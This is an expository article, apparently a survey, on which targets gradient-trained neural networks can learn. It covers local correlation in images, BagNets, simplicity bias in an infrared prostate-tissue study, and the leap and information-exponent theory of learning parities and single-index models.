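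Biased input bits do not guarantee that a target is easy to learn, however. For any fixed set of biases, Cornacchia and colleagues describe a target that is as hard to learn as parity is on fair bits. It is the product of the relevant bits, each with its average subtracted and then rescaled, and it has no correlation with any smaller group of bits. Such targets are rare, and a small change in the biases makes them easy, but they show that local correlation depends on both the inputs and the target.

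### Necessary for one algorithm or for all

The layerwise algorithm needs each influential gate to have some covariance with the label, because a neural gate without it becomes constant and stays constant. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) argued that every gradient-based method needs local correlation. Tree-structured circuits include all parities, and on fair bits any gradient method with a little noise needs about $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ steps to learn parities on $\log n$ bits. This proves that no such method can learn the whole family on every distribution, but it leaves open whether learning fails in every case without local correlation.

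The label $x_1x_2$ on fair bits violates the assumption, since neither bit alone predicts it. Even the layerwise algorithm still learns it if the two bits are neighbours, because its first layer processes them together. Ordinary networks also learn parities of three or four scattered fair bits, though with more computation, even when no single bit and no product of only some of the relevant bits correlates with the label.

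On the parity with one fair bit, layerwise training on the tree loses most of the relevant bits because it relies on each gate's own correlation with the label. But the fair bit, $x_1$, does correlate with the label, and the products $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_2x_3$ correlate with it increasingly strongly. A network that trains all its layers together could in principle find $x_1$ first and then add the other bits one by one. The difficulty for such a network would lie in how many new bits it must find at once, and bits that predict nothing by themselves would be no obstacle.

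## Local correlation in real images, and a case where it misleads

Nobody can write down the target function for photographs, so nobody can check the local correlation assumption gate by gate. It is easier to test what the assumption requires of the input, by training a classifier on one small piece of each image and comparing its accuracy with guessing.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz ran this test in 2020 on patches of 3 by 3 pixels, less than 1% of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. Each pixel has three colour values, so the classifier received 27 numbers. It was linear, meaning that it scored each class by a weighted sum of these numbers. They repeated the test on ImageNet, a benchmark with larger photographs and 1,000 classes. Researchers often report ImageNet results as top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the five with the highest scores. In the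 2019 version, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz had used a small network with two hidden layers instead of a linear classifier.

| Data and measure | Classifier on one 3×3 patch | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Linear | 18.0–21.3% | 10% |
| ImageNet, top-1 | Linear | 0.25–0.46% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, top-5 | Linear | 1.2–1.5% | 0.5% |
| ImageNet, top-5 | Two hidden layers | 2.6% | 0.5% |

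Each range runs from the worst patch position to the best. Even the worst position beat chance, which matters because the assumption covers every influential part of the input. The advantage on CIFAR-10 is 8 to 11 points, which would be detectable with a few hundred images, whereas the signal in the biased parity takes hundreds of thousands of examples to detect.

Nine pixels can hold little besides a colour and a hint of an edge, so much of this signal is probably colour. A blue patch suggests a ship or an aeroplane, and a brown one a deer or a horse. The network's higher score suggests the patch also holds some information that a weighted sum misses. This is still weak learning, and it concerns only the lowest level of the computation.

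### Readouts from a trained network

To test intermediate results, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz used ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet, as a stand-in for the unknown target function. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position of the image, so each layer produces a grid of positions with a list of numbers at each. In several layers, they trained a linear classifier at each position in a 7 by 7 grid to predict the class from that position's list alone. Top-5 accuracy rose towards the higher layers and the centre of the image, and it was well above 0.5% even in early layers far from the centre. They took this to confirm that local correlation holds for ImageNet.

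The argument is partly circular. Training adjusts every layer to make the label easier to predict, and this network trained on the same labels that the readouts predict from its layers. The readouts are meant to show which property of the data made successful training possible, but they may instead reflect the fact that training succeeded.

The test can mislead on parity. Barak and colleagues trained networks that learned a parity of three fair bits. A linear readout from the last hidden layer of such a network predicts the label perfectly, because the network's output is a weighted sum of that layer. The network would therefore pass the test at its last hidden layer, even though the data have no local correlation.

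The objection is weaker for the early layers. A position in an early layer depends only on a small patch of the image, and training cannot add information about the label that the patch does not contain. A position in a late layer depends on most of the image, so its accuracy is not evidence about small parts. Better evidence comes from existing experiments on networks that never combine distant parts of the image, and on features learned without labels.

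### Networks restricted to small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, changed ResNet-50 so that each of its final features depends on a patch of only $q$ by $q$ pixels. They did this by shrinking most of its 3 by 3 filters to single pixels. The resulting network, which they called a BagNet, computes 2,048 features $\phi(x_p)$ from each patch $x_p$, turns them into a score for each class $c$ with a list of weights $v_c$, and averages over all $N$ patches:

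$$s_c(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} v_c \cdot \phi(x_p).$$

The average is the same whatever order the patches are in, so the network cannot use their arrangement. It also cannot use combinations of patches, for example by giving a wheel more weight when there is a saddle above it.

The network reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy with patches of 17 by 17 pixels, about 0.6% of the image's area. This matched AlexNet, the network whose 2012 results made deep learning popular. Accuracy rose to 87.6% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the area. Older systems that counted hand-designed local features had reached at most 75%. The exact strength of each patch's score mattered little, since top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 points when Brendel and Bethge used a well-chosen threshold to replace every score with a yes or no. Combining weak evidence from many small patches is therefore enough to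 classify most ImageNet photographs.

A network that sums patch scores cannot reproduce a parity of fair bits spread so widely that no patch contains all the relevant ones, whatever patch features it uses. Each patch score has zero correlation with the label, because at least one relevant bit lies outside the patch and averages to zero. So the sum of the scores has zero correlation with the label too. But if the sign of the sum matched the label on every input, the product of the sum and the label would always be positive and could not average to zero. The BagNet results therefore distinguish ImageNet from this standard hard case.

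Some of the predictive patches lie outside the object. The BagNets often recognised the tench, a large freshwater fish, by human fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the photograph. They recognised book jackets mainly by the text on the cover, and so confused them with printed T-shirts and websites. Such correlations help on test images from the same source but would fail elsewhere.

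Ordinary networks behave somewhat like BagNets. Brendel and Bethge masked patches of an image one at a time and then all together. If the patches do not interact, the separate effects should add up to the joint effect. For VGG-16, an older convolutional network, they nearly did when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on images scrambled into textures that keep local features but destroy the overall shape. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant parts of the image, so the last gains in accuracy seem to come from structure that separate patch scores do not capture.

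BagNets still learn their patch features from labels. Chen, Bardes and colleagues (2022), in *Bag of Image Patch Embedding Behind the Success of Self-Supervised Learning*, removed the labels from this stage. They cut two random patches from each image, altered their colours, and trained a network to give similar features to patches from the same image while keeping the features as a whole spread out. For one version of this method, they proved that training fits the inner product of two patches' feature vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$ to the ratio

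$$\frac{p(x_1, x_2)}{p(x_1)\,p(x_2)},$$

which is large if patches $x_1$ and $x_2$ occur in the same image more often than coincidence would explain. Chen and colleagues then froze the network, averaged its features over many patches, and trained only a linear classifier with labels. The ranges below cover four variants of the training method, and ImageNet-100 is a subset with 100 classes.

| Data | Patch size | One patch | Average of many patches | Standard training, whole image |
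|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14×14 | 82.1–83.6% | 90.8–91.5% | 90.1–90.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | 100×100 | 45.6–47.3% | 76.1–77.9% | 77.3–78.0% |

These patches are fairly large, covering about a fifth of the image, but on the full ImageNet, patches of 32 by 32 pixels still gave 62% top-1 accuracy. This largely answers the circularity objection, since the features that predict the labels were learned without them. However, the features still come from a network, and nobody can confirm that they match the intermediate results of the true target function.

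Ordinary networks use the arrangement of patches, even though a learner can do without it. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cut images into square tiles and shuffled them. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 83% of its original accuracy when the tiles formed a 3 by 3 grid, but only 28% with a 6 by 6 grid, where each tile is about 37 pixels wide. The same architecture with a modern training recipe kept 62%, and human participants kept 76%. BagNets do well with patches of about this size because they trained without access to the arrangement. The ordinary networks trained on intact images and came to rely on contours that the finer grid breaks. Shuffling also creates false edges between tiles, which may account for part of the loss.

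Burgert and colleagues found that the most useful local feature depends on the type of image. Networks relied most on local shape when trained on everyday photographs, more on texture when trained on satellite and aerial images, and more on colour when trained on medical images. In one kind of medical image, the counterpart of colour is a chemical measurement that predicts the label unusually well, and the local signal hinders learning.

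### The same tissue in infrared and in colour

An infrared microscope measures how strongly each point of a tissue sample absorbs light in several infrared bands. Proteins, nucleic acids and lipids absorb differently, so each pixel carries information about the tissue's chemistry. Pathologists normally look at tissue stained with the dyes haematoxylin and eosin, which colour cell nuclei blue or purple and their surroundings pink. In *Anatomy of a Failure* (2026), Oh, Kwark and colleagues imaged 51 prostate sections from 14 patients in ten infrared bands, then stained the same sections and photographed them in ordinary colour. After aligning the images, they had 9,639 pairs of 256-by-256-pixel tiles. About 31% of the tiles contained tumour, so always answering "no tumour" is right about 69% of the time.

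Oh and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on each type of image, using 15 random splits that never put the same patient in both the training and the test set.

| Input to the network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stained tissue in colour | 90.1% | 83.9% |
| Infrared, ten bands | 87.6% | 76.4% |
| Virtual stain computed from infrared | 89.5% | 83.2% |

The infrared network beat the constant guess by about 7 points, and the colour network beat it by about 15. Because there were so few patients, the 95% ranges of the two test accuracies overlap slightly. The networks were also scored on how reliably they rank tumour tiles above other tiles. The infrared network scored 83.0% and the colour network 90.8%, and the 95% ranges of these scores do not overlap. Someone who had tested only the infrared network might have thought its 76.4% accuracy respectable.

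The virtual stain tests one possible explanation, that the infrared images lack the necessary information. Oh and colleagues trained a second network to convert infrared tiles into imitations of the stained ones, and a classifier trained on the imitations reached 83.2% accuracy. The conversion cannot add information about a tile that its input does not contain, so the infrared images must hold enough for at least this accuracy. Converting in the other direction worked less well, which suggests that the infrared images contain more information than the stained ones. Infrared networks also classified about 6% of the samples correctly that colour networks got wrong. However, the converter learned from real stained images, which the plain infrared network did not have. The test therefore shows that the information is present, but a network trained on labels alone might need many more examples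 to find it.

Another test shows that the infrared network, a 50-layer network built for images, was doing roughly the work of a classifier that reads only the ten numbers in a tile's average spectrum. Oh and colleagues lowered the resolution of the tiles in stages and retrained the networks each time, until every tile was a single uniform colour or, for infrared, a single average spectrum. By then the colour network had lost more than 20% in accuracy, which left it no better than the constant guess. The infrared network had lost less than 0.5%, and its predictions agreed with those of the full-resolution network on 84% of the tiles, including shared mistakes.

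Full resolution raised accuracy on the infrared training set by about five points, but the gain vanished on new patients, so the network had learned some spatial detail that did not generalize. The practical harm was greatest for small tumours, because the rest of the tile dominates the average and dilutes their spectrum.

The infrared images have ten channels and the colour images three, but the extra channels do not seem to explain the trouble. Oh and colleagues compressed the ten bands to three in three ways, and none improved on the original 76.4%. Two methods that ignore the labels gave 69.6% and 68.5%, and a small network trained on the labels gave 74.3%. By several estimates, the features in the infrared network's last layer also varied in fewer dimensions than those in the colour network's. If the extra channels were the cause, they should have varied in more.

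### An easy signal removes the pressure to learn

Oh and colleagues attribute the failure to the infrared spectrum being readable directly from the pixels, fitting most of the training labels, and partly generalising to new patients. The average spectrum alone reaches 82.6% on the training set and 76.0% on the test set. Both networks learn colour or its infrared equivalent first because it is the easiest feature to find. In the stained images, colour doesn't account for many of the labels, and the remaining error drives the network to learn textures and shapes. In the infrared images, the spectrum already accounts for most labels, so little error remains to drive such learning. The network fits many of the remaining tiles with small adjustments that do not generalise.

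The gradient makes this reasoning concrete. Write $t = 1$ for a tile with tumour and $t = 0$ for one without, and let $p(x)$ be the network's estimated probability of tumour. If a feature $g(x)$ enters the network's score with weight $a$, the gradient of the usual classification loss $L$ for this weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[(t - p(x))\,g(x)\big].$$

Each tile is weighted in training in proportion to the network's current error on it. When the network gives a tumour tile a 0.5 probability of being tumour, the tile has weight 0.5. Once learning from the spectrum has raised that probability to 0.95, the weight is 0.05, so a spatial feature that would be useful on this tile receives a tenth of the earlier training signal.

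Two more results fit the explanation. On tiles that are harder to learn, the colour network relied more on texture and fine detail, while the infrared network continued to rely on the spectrum. Oh and colleagues also trained networks on one infrared band at a time. The more a band contributed to classification by average spectrum, the less its network responded to fine spatial detail. Test accuracy showed no clear relation to that contribution. These are correlations across tiles and bands, so they support the explanation but don't prove it.

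The comparison also has weaknesses. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that taking all the labels from the stained images may favour networks that look for the same patterns as a pathologist. Training lasted 1,000 steps of 64 tiles, or roughly ten passes through the training set, and more spatial features might have emerged with longer training. Spatial context can also help with infrared images, as it did in a study of prostate tissue classification by O'Leary and colleagues, which Oh and colleagues discuss. That study labelled individual pixels instead of whole tiles, which gives the network far more labels to fit.

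### Simplicity bias before the infrared study

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest features that predict the label. Researchers in the late 2010s mostly regarded it as helpful, since a preference for simple rules could explain why large networks do not merely memorise their training data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can also do harm.

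Shah and colleagues built images by placing a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. Every image in one class combined a zero with a car, and every image in the other combined a one with a truck. Either half is enough to identify the class, and a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. Four standard architectures trained on the combined images all reached 100% by using only the digit. Randomly swapping the photographs between test images did not change the predictions, while swapping the digits reduced accuracy to chance.

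Ignoring the photographs did not reduce accuracy here, because the digit predicted the label perfectly. In another experiment, the simple feature was imperfect. Each input had 50 coordinates, and a single threshold on one of them gave the right label 95% of the time. Each of the others determined the label perfectly, but its values fell into seven bands with alternating labels, which take six thresholds to separate. Networks trained without the simple coordinate reached 100% accuracy, but networks trained with it stayed at about 95% and did not use the others, even after a search over step sizes, batch sizes and other settings. Neither combining several networks nor adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause errors, removed the bias.

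| Data | Easy signal alone | Network given everything | Known to be reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit above photograph | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Imperfect threshold plus banded coordinates | 95% | about 95% | 100% |
| Infrared tissue | 76.0% | 76.4% | 83.2% |

The obvious objection was that these data were artificial. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) observed that earlier demonstrations had relied on partly synthetic data because the field had no general and rigorous definition of a feature. The infrared study uses real measurements, and its easy signal is chemistry that a good classifier should use, unlike the digit, which has nothing to do with cars.

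This difference may explain which remedies worked. Oh and colleagues tried many general methods for reducing simplicity bias and overfitting, such as random changes to the infrared bands, extra weight on misclassified tiles, and newer architectures. The best, which trains a second network with more weight on the first one's mistakes, reached 80.4%. Oh and colleagues suggest that many of these methods suppress the easy signal, which in this case discards real information along with the misleading part.

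Methods that used the virtual stain did better. A network that received only infrared tiles but had to produce the stained image as well as the diagnosis reached 83.2%. An average spectrum doesn't contain the details of a stained image, so the network has to learn spatial structure to do the added task well. Processing the infrared and virtually stained images separately and merging their features at the end gave 84.7%, the highest figure in the study, although the uncertainty is too large to rank it above the 83.9% for real stains. Starting from the weights of a classifier trained on virtual stains helped much less, giving 78.3% to 79.1%. These methods require paired images of the same tissue, which many scientific fields do not have.

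### Correlation with what remains to be learned

The infrared tiles do have local correlation. If a band's average over a tile covaries with the label, then so does its value at some individual pixels, because the covariance of an average is the average of the covariances. By this measure, infrared images should be easier to learn than the other type, and they are, up to 76%. A strong local signal makes weak learning easy, but in ordinary training it does not guarantee that the network learns the rest.

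The layerwise algorithm of Malach and Shalev-Shwartz avoids this problem because it in effect trains each neural gate separately, so a gate that predicts the label well doesn't weaken the training signal for its neighbours. When all layers train together on one loss, a feature that predicts the label well can reduce the gradient for the others. Before the network has learned anything, $p(x)$ is roughly constant. If it equals the share of tumour tiles, the expectation $\mathbb{E}[(t-p)\,g]$ in the gradient formula is exactly the covariance between the feature and the label, which is the quantity local correlation concerns. Later in training, the expectation measures how well the feature predicts the network's remaining errors.

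Local correlation at the start of training therefore does not determine how training ends. A feature that predicts the label well may add little once the model has learned an easier one, and a feature with no initial correlation can become useful later, as in the parity with one fair bit. Whether learning continues depends on the order in which features begin to affect the gradient.

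## Low-order structure: how many variables must be found at once

A bit that predicts nothing by itself can become useful once the network has found another bit. Theorists formalize this by writing the target as a sum of terms and counting how many unknown variables each term adds to those already found. For simple inputs and a simple version of gradient descent, this count predicts how many training steps it takes to learn the target.

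### Splitting a target into terms

When the inputs are independent fair bits, every function $h$ of them is a weighted sum of parities:

$$h(x) = \sum_S \hat{h}(S)\,\chi_S(x), \qquad \hat{h}(S) = \mathbb{E}[h(x)\,\chi_S(x)].$$

Here $\chi_S$ is the product of the bits in the set $S$, and the order of a term is the number of bits in it. The majority vote of three bits, for example, equals $\frac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3)$, which has three terms of order one and one of order three. A five-bit parity is a single term of order five.

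Gradient descent picks up low-order terms first because they produce larger gradients. Take a hidden unit that outputs $\sigma(w \cdot x)$, where $\sigma$ is a smooth activation function, and that enters the network's output with weight $a$. Early in training the network's output is close to zero, and gradient descent on the squared loss pushes the weight $w_i$ in proportion to

$$a\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(x)\,\sigma'(w \cdot x)\,x_i\big].$$

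Suppose $h = x_1x_2x_3$ and $i = 1$. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, which leaves $\mathbb{E}[x_2x_3\,\sigma'(w \cdot x)]$. This average is nonzero only because $\sigma'(w \cdot x)$ depends slightly on both $x_2$ and $x_3$. To leading order it equals $c_3w_2w_3$, where $c_r$ is the average $r$-th derivative of $\sigma$. With $d$ inputs, random initial weights are about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, so the average is of order $1/d$.

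A term of order $k$ contributes a gradient that is multiplied by $k-1$ other small weights, so its size is $d^{-(k-1)/2}$, ignoring constant factors. For 128 bits, that is 1 for a single bit, 0.09 for a pair, 0.008 for a triple and 0.00006 for five bits.

### One hidden direction

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, worked out what such small gradients cost when the label depends on a single unknown direction. The input $x$ consists of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, and the label is $y = g(z)$ with $z = w^* \cdot x$ for an unknown vector $w^*$ of length one. Hermite polynomials now take the place of products of bits. The first three are $\mathrm{He}_1(z) = z$, $\mathrm{He}_2(z) = z^2 - 1$ and $\mathrm{He}_3(z) = z^3 - 3z$, and any two of them are uncorrelated when $z$ is Gaussian. The information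 exponent of $g$ is the order of the first one that correlates with the label:

$$k = \min\{\,j \ge 1 : \mathbb{E}[g(z)\,\mathrm{He}_j(z)] \neq 0\,\}.$$

Any increasing function, such as a sigmoid, has exponent 1. The function $z^2$ has exponent 2, and $z^3 - 3z$ has exponent 3. A small change to $g$ can change the exponent substantially. For example, $z^3 - 2.9z$ has exponent 1 because it includes a small multiple of $\mathrm{He}_1$.

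Let $m = w \cdot w^*$ be the overlap between a hidden unit's weights and the true direction, with $w$ scaled to length one. At a random start, $m$ is about $1/\sqrt{d}$. When $m$ is near zero, the loss falls in proportion to $m^k$, so its slope is of order $m^{k-1}$.

In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) roughly estimate the number of steps from this slope. Suppose $k$ is at least 3 and each step has size $\eta$ and uses one new example. The noise adds up like a random walk, to about $\eta\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, and must stay below the initial overlap of $d^{-1/2}$. For the slope to make the overlap large, the total movement $\eta T$ must reach about $d^{k/2-1}$. Dividing the second condition by the first gives $\sqrt{T} \ge d^{(k-1)/2}$, or $T \ge d^{k-1}$.

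Ben Arous and colleagues proved these rates for one-pass training, which uses each example once. Up to logarithmic factors, training needs on the order of $d$ examples when the exponent $k$ is 1 or 2, and $d^{k-1}$ when it is 3 or more. They also proved that with fewer examples, the overlap stays near zero. Once training has roughly found the direction, about $d$ more examples are enough to refine it. With 1,000 inputs and $k = 3$, finding the direction takes on the order of a million examples, and refining it takes about a thousand.

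### A staircase against a lone product

When the label depends on several variables, finding one can make the next easier to find. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two targets that each depend on three of $d$ fair bits, $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_2x_3$. Any method that only learns weights for a fixed set of features needs on the order of $d^3$ samples to learn either target. Gradient descent on a network behaves very differently on the two. Omitting the common factor $a$, the formula above gives the following leading pushes on a hidden unit's weights.

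| Weight | Target $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ | Target $x_1x_2x_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | $c_1$ | $c_3w_2w_3$ |
| $w_2$ | $c_2w_1$ | $c_3w_1w_3$ |
| $w_3$ | $c_3w_1(w_2 + w_3)$ | $c_3w_1w_2$ |
| Irrelevant $w_j$ | $c_3w_1w_j$ | $c_5w_1w_2w_3w_j$ |

With the staircase, $w_1$ grows at a steady rate from the first step, however many irrelevant bits there are. The push on $w_2$ is multiplied by $w_1$, so it strengthens as $w_1$ grows, and the push on $w_3$ is multiplied by both $w_1$ and $w_2$. If all three start at zero, they initially grow in proportion to $t$, $t^2$ and $t^4$, where $t$ is the training time. The push on an irrelevant weight is multiplied by that weight itself, so an irrelevant weight that starts tiny stays tiny for a long time.

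When the target is the product alone, the gradient on each of the three relevant weights is proportional to the product of the other two, which start out tiny. None of the three can grow appreciably before the others, and if all of them started at exactly zero, they would never move. By the estimate above, learning takes on the order of $d^2$ steps, compared with $d$ for the staircase. For 128 bits, that is 16,384 steps versus 128, each times some constant.

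Abbe and colleagues (2022) generalized this example to a condition on the target. A target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. The sum $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$ has the property, but $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ does not, because $x_3$ and $x_4$ appear only together. Abbe and colleagues proved that a target must have this property to be learned to arbitrarily small error from a number of samples proportional to $d$. Their theorem covers uniform bits, a fixed number of relevant variables, and wide one-hidden-layer networks that see each example once.

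The property is also nearly sufficient. The exceptions are targets with certain symmetries, such as $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_4$. Swapping $x_1$ with $x_2$ and $x_3$ with $x_4$ leaves this target unchanged, so training keeps $w_1$ equal to $w_2$ in every hidden unit, and the network must give $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_3$ the same coefficient. Almost any change to the target's coefficients removes the problem. The proof of sufficiency relies on an impractical activation function, a polynomial of degree $2^{24}$ (about 17 million) for three relevant variables. For plain staircases like the one in the table, many ordinary smooth activations suffice.

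### The leap

The leap extends this condition to targets whose terms add several variables at once. If $S_1, \dots, S_m$ are the sets of variables in the target's terms, then

$$\mathrm{Leap}(h) = \min_{\text{orderings}}\ \max_i\ \big|S_i \setminus (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_{i-1})\big|.$$

The leap is the largest number of new variables that any term adds when the terms are ordered to make this number as small as possible. The terms of $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6x_7$ add one, two and four variables, so the leap is 4. For Gaussian inputs, a variable that enters through $\mathrm{He}_k$ counts $k$ times, and for a single hidden direction the leap equals the information exponent.

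Abbe and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that, with rare exceptions, ordinary fully connected networks trained in one pass on the squared loss need about $d^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$ steps to learn a target of leap $L$. For a single parity, this is the same $n^{k-1}$ rate as in the five-bit example. They proved the rate for certain sums of products of Gaussian inputs, where each product contains the one before it. The proof assumes that the network is trained one layer at a time and that its weights are capped.

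Their experiments did not need those devices. They trained both layers of a network with 300 hidden units on 100 fair bits. The target had four terms, which were the products of the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The error stayed flat for long stretches and dropped sharply each time the network found the next group of bits. The first bit took roughly $d$ steps, the next two groups of four bits took about $d^3$ each, and the last group of five bits took about $d^4$. Deeper networks showed the same pattern on other targets.

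The leap conjecture also predicts that adding easier terms to a hard target can make it faster to learn. A six-bit parity has leap 6, so with 100 input bits the conjecture gives $100^5$, or ten billion, steps. Adding the term $x_1x_2x_3$ lowers the leap to 3 and the estimate to 10,000 steps. A full staircase lowers the estimate to about 100 steps. All three targets depend on the same six bits and have the same degree, so neither the number of relevant variables nor the degree explains the difference.

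Other methods that learn features gradually show a similar order of learning. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) analyses a method without a neural network, which repeatedly fits the data and then gives more weight to the inputs that influenced the fit. For the target $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + x_3x_4x_6$, slightly more than $d$ samples are enough for it to learn the first three terms, which form the part with leap 1. The last term is outside that part because it adds two new variables, $x_4$ and $x_6$, at once.

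A low leap guarantees easy learning only when few variables matter. If the label is a weighted sum of 50 bits plus the parity of many of them, the leap is 1 because the network can find every relevant variable from the sum. The network must still fit the long parity, which Abbe and colleagues expect to be hard. They observed that even when a leap-1 target depended on only three Gaussian inputs, a network with one hidden layer found those inputs quickly but struggled to combine them correctly. A deeper network did better.

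### Why biased bits make parity easier

The expansion also explains why biased bits help. The products of the bits are no longer uncorrelated when each bit averages $\mu$ instead of zero, so the expansion needs centred variables. Write

$$x_i = \mu + s\,\phi_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{1 - \mu^2},$$

where $\phi_i$ has average zero and variance one. Multiplying out the five-bit parity gives

$$x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5 = \prod_{i=1}^{5}(\mu + s\,\phi_i) = \sum_{S} \mu^{5-|S|}\,s^{|S|} \prod_{i \in S}\phi_i.$$

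When the bits are fair, $\mu = 0$ and only the term with all five variables remains. Any bias makes all 32 terms appear, including the five of order one, so the leap drops from 5 to 1. In the running example, where $\mu = 0.2$, the terms have the following sizes.

| Order | Number of terms | Coefficient of each | Share of the label's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.0016 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 10 | 0.0077 | 0.06% |
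| 3 | 10 | 0.038 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.18 | 17.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.90 | 81.5% |

For independent input bits, local correlation is a special case of low-order structure. The assumption of Malach and Shalev-Shwartz implies that every relevant bit has a nonzero covariance with the label. The coefficient of $\phi_i$ is this covariance divided by the bit's standard deviation, so every relevant variable has its own first-order term and the leap is 1. The converse does not hold, because the staircase $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ on fair bits also has leap 1, but $x_2$ and $x_3$ are uncorrelated with the label.

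The parity with one fair bit, $x_1$, also has leap 1, because its terms $\phi_1$, $\phi_1\phi_2$, $\phi_1\phi_2\phi_3$ and so on form a staircase. Layerwise training on the tree still fails for this parity. With two or more fair bits, the leap equals the number of fair bits.

This account fits the experiment in which Cornacchia and colleagues saw the plateaus disappear as the bias grew, since their target has leap 3 on fair bits and leap 1 on biased ones. It also fits the target they built to stay hard on biased bits, because that target's leap equals its number of relevant variables. These are only consistency checks, because the conjecture about the leap covers fair bits and Gaussian inputs, and Abbe and colleagues left other inputs to future work.

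### The same data with a different algorithm

All these step counts apply when training uses each example once and the gradient depends on the label only through correlations, as it does for the squared loss. An algorithm that first transforms the label can learn in far fewer steps.

The label $y = z^3 - 3z$ has information exponent 3 and no correlation with $z$, because $\mathbb{E}[yz] = 3 - 3 = 0$. But $y$ exceeds 2 only when $z$ exceeds 2, so a learner that keeps only the examples with labels above 2 and averages their inputs gets a vector that points along the hidden direction. Cubing the labels also makes them correlate with $z$, since $\mathbb{E}[y^3z] = 324$.

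*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines the generative exponent $k^*$ as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. Polynomials of one hidden direction have a generative exponent of 2 if they are even and 1 otherwise, however high their information exponent. The paper gives an efficient algorithm that needs about $d^{\max(1,\,k^*/2)}$ samples, and proves that statistical query algorithms cannot do substantially better. Some functions remain hard by this measure, such as $z^2e^{-z^2}$, which has $k^* = 4$ and needs about $d^2$ samples, although a brute-force search would need only about $d$.

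Gradient descent can transform labels without being designed to. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani et al., 2024) shows this with two gradient steps on the same batch. The first step adds to the weights $w$ a small multiple of each training input $x_\nu$, in proportion to its label $y_\nu$. When the second step reuses the example, $w \cdot x_\nu$ has shifted by an amount that depends on $y_\nu$. The second gradient contains $y_\nu\,\sigma'(w \cdot x_\nu)$, which therefore includes higher powers of the label.

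With 5,000 input variables, batches of 15,000 examples and the target $z^3 - 3z$, two training steps on the same batch gave a clear overlap with the hidden direction. Training on fresh batches gave none, even though it used more data. This disproved a conjecture in the 2023 paper by Abbe and colleagues that reusing examples could lower the number of samples needed only to about $d^{L/2}$.

Reuse does not help with every target. For an even function of one hidden direction, $z$ and $-z$ always have the same label, so no transformation of the label can correlate with $z$. If the label is the product $z_1z_2z_3$ of three Gaussian inputs, changing the signs of $z_1$ and $z_2$ leaves it unchanged, so no function of the label correlates with either input. The same argument applies to $z_3$. Dandi and colleagues proved that when all the relevant directions are of this kind, no fixed number of steps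 on a batch of size proportional to $d$ finds any of them.

Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, showed that reusing a batch helps only if the first of the two steps is large enough. With small steps, the higher powers of the label are too weak to matter, and the information exponent again determines the number of samples. They also found that training can succeed without reuse or a new loss if each iteration first updates the output weights with a large step and then updates the hidden weights. The gradient then contains the square of the label, which is enough for targets such as $z^3 - 3z$. They also discuss a 2024 result by Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro that replacing the squared loss can reduce the number of samples below what the information exponent requires, without reusing examples.

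A low leap is therefore necessary only for particular algorithms. Transforming the label helps little in classification, however. A label with two values, $+1$ and $-1$, has no useful transformations, because every function of it has the form $\alpha + \beta y$. *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020) cites a general version of this point, that any statistical query algorithm needs only correlations when the input distribution is fixed. Parities on fair bits remain hard. With more classes, a network that has a separate output for each class already receives everything a transformation of the label could provide.

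Numerical labels do not guarantee that learning is easy either. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) proves that sums of many different features can remain hard to learn for all statistical query algorithms. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) shows that heavy noise can make learning much harder even when the generative exponent is low.

### What a measurement on real data would require

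The experiments above use synthetic data whose terms the experimenters chose. The patch classifiers offer some indirect evidence about photographs. A weighted sum of 27 pixel values beats chance on CIFAR-10, so the labels very probably have first-order terms. Each term in a BagNet combines only pixels that fit in one patch, but a patch of 33 by 33 pixels holds more than 3,000 values, and the patch's score may contain terms of any order in those values.

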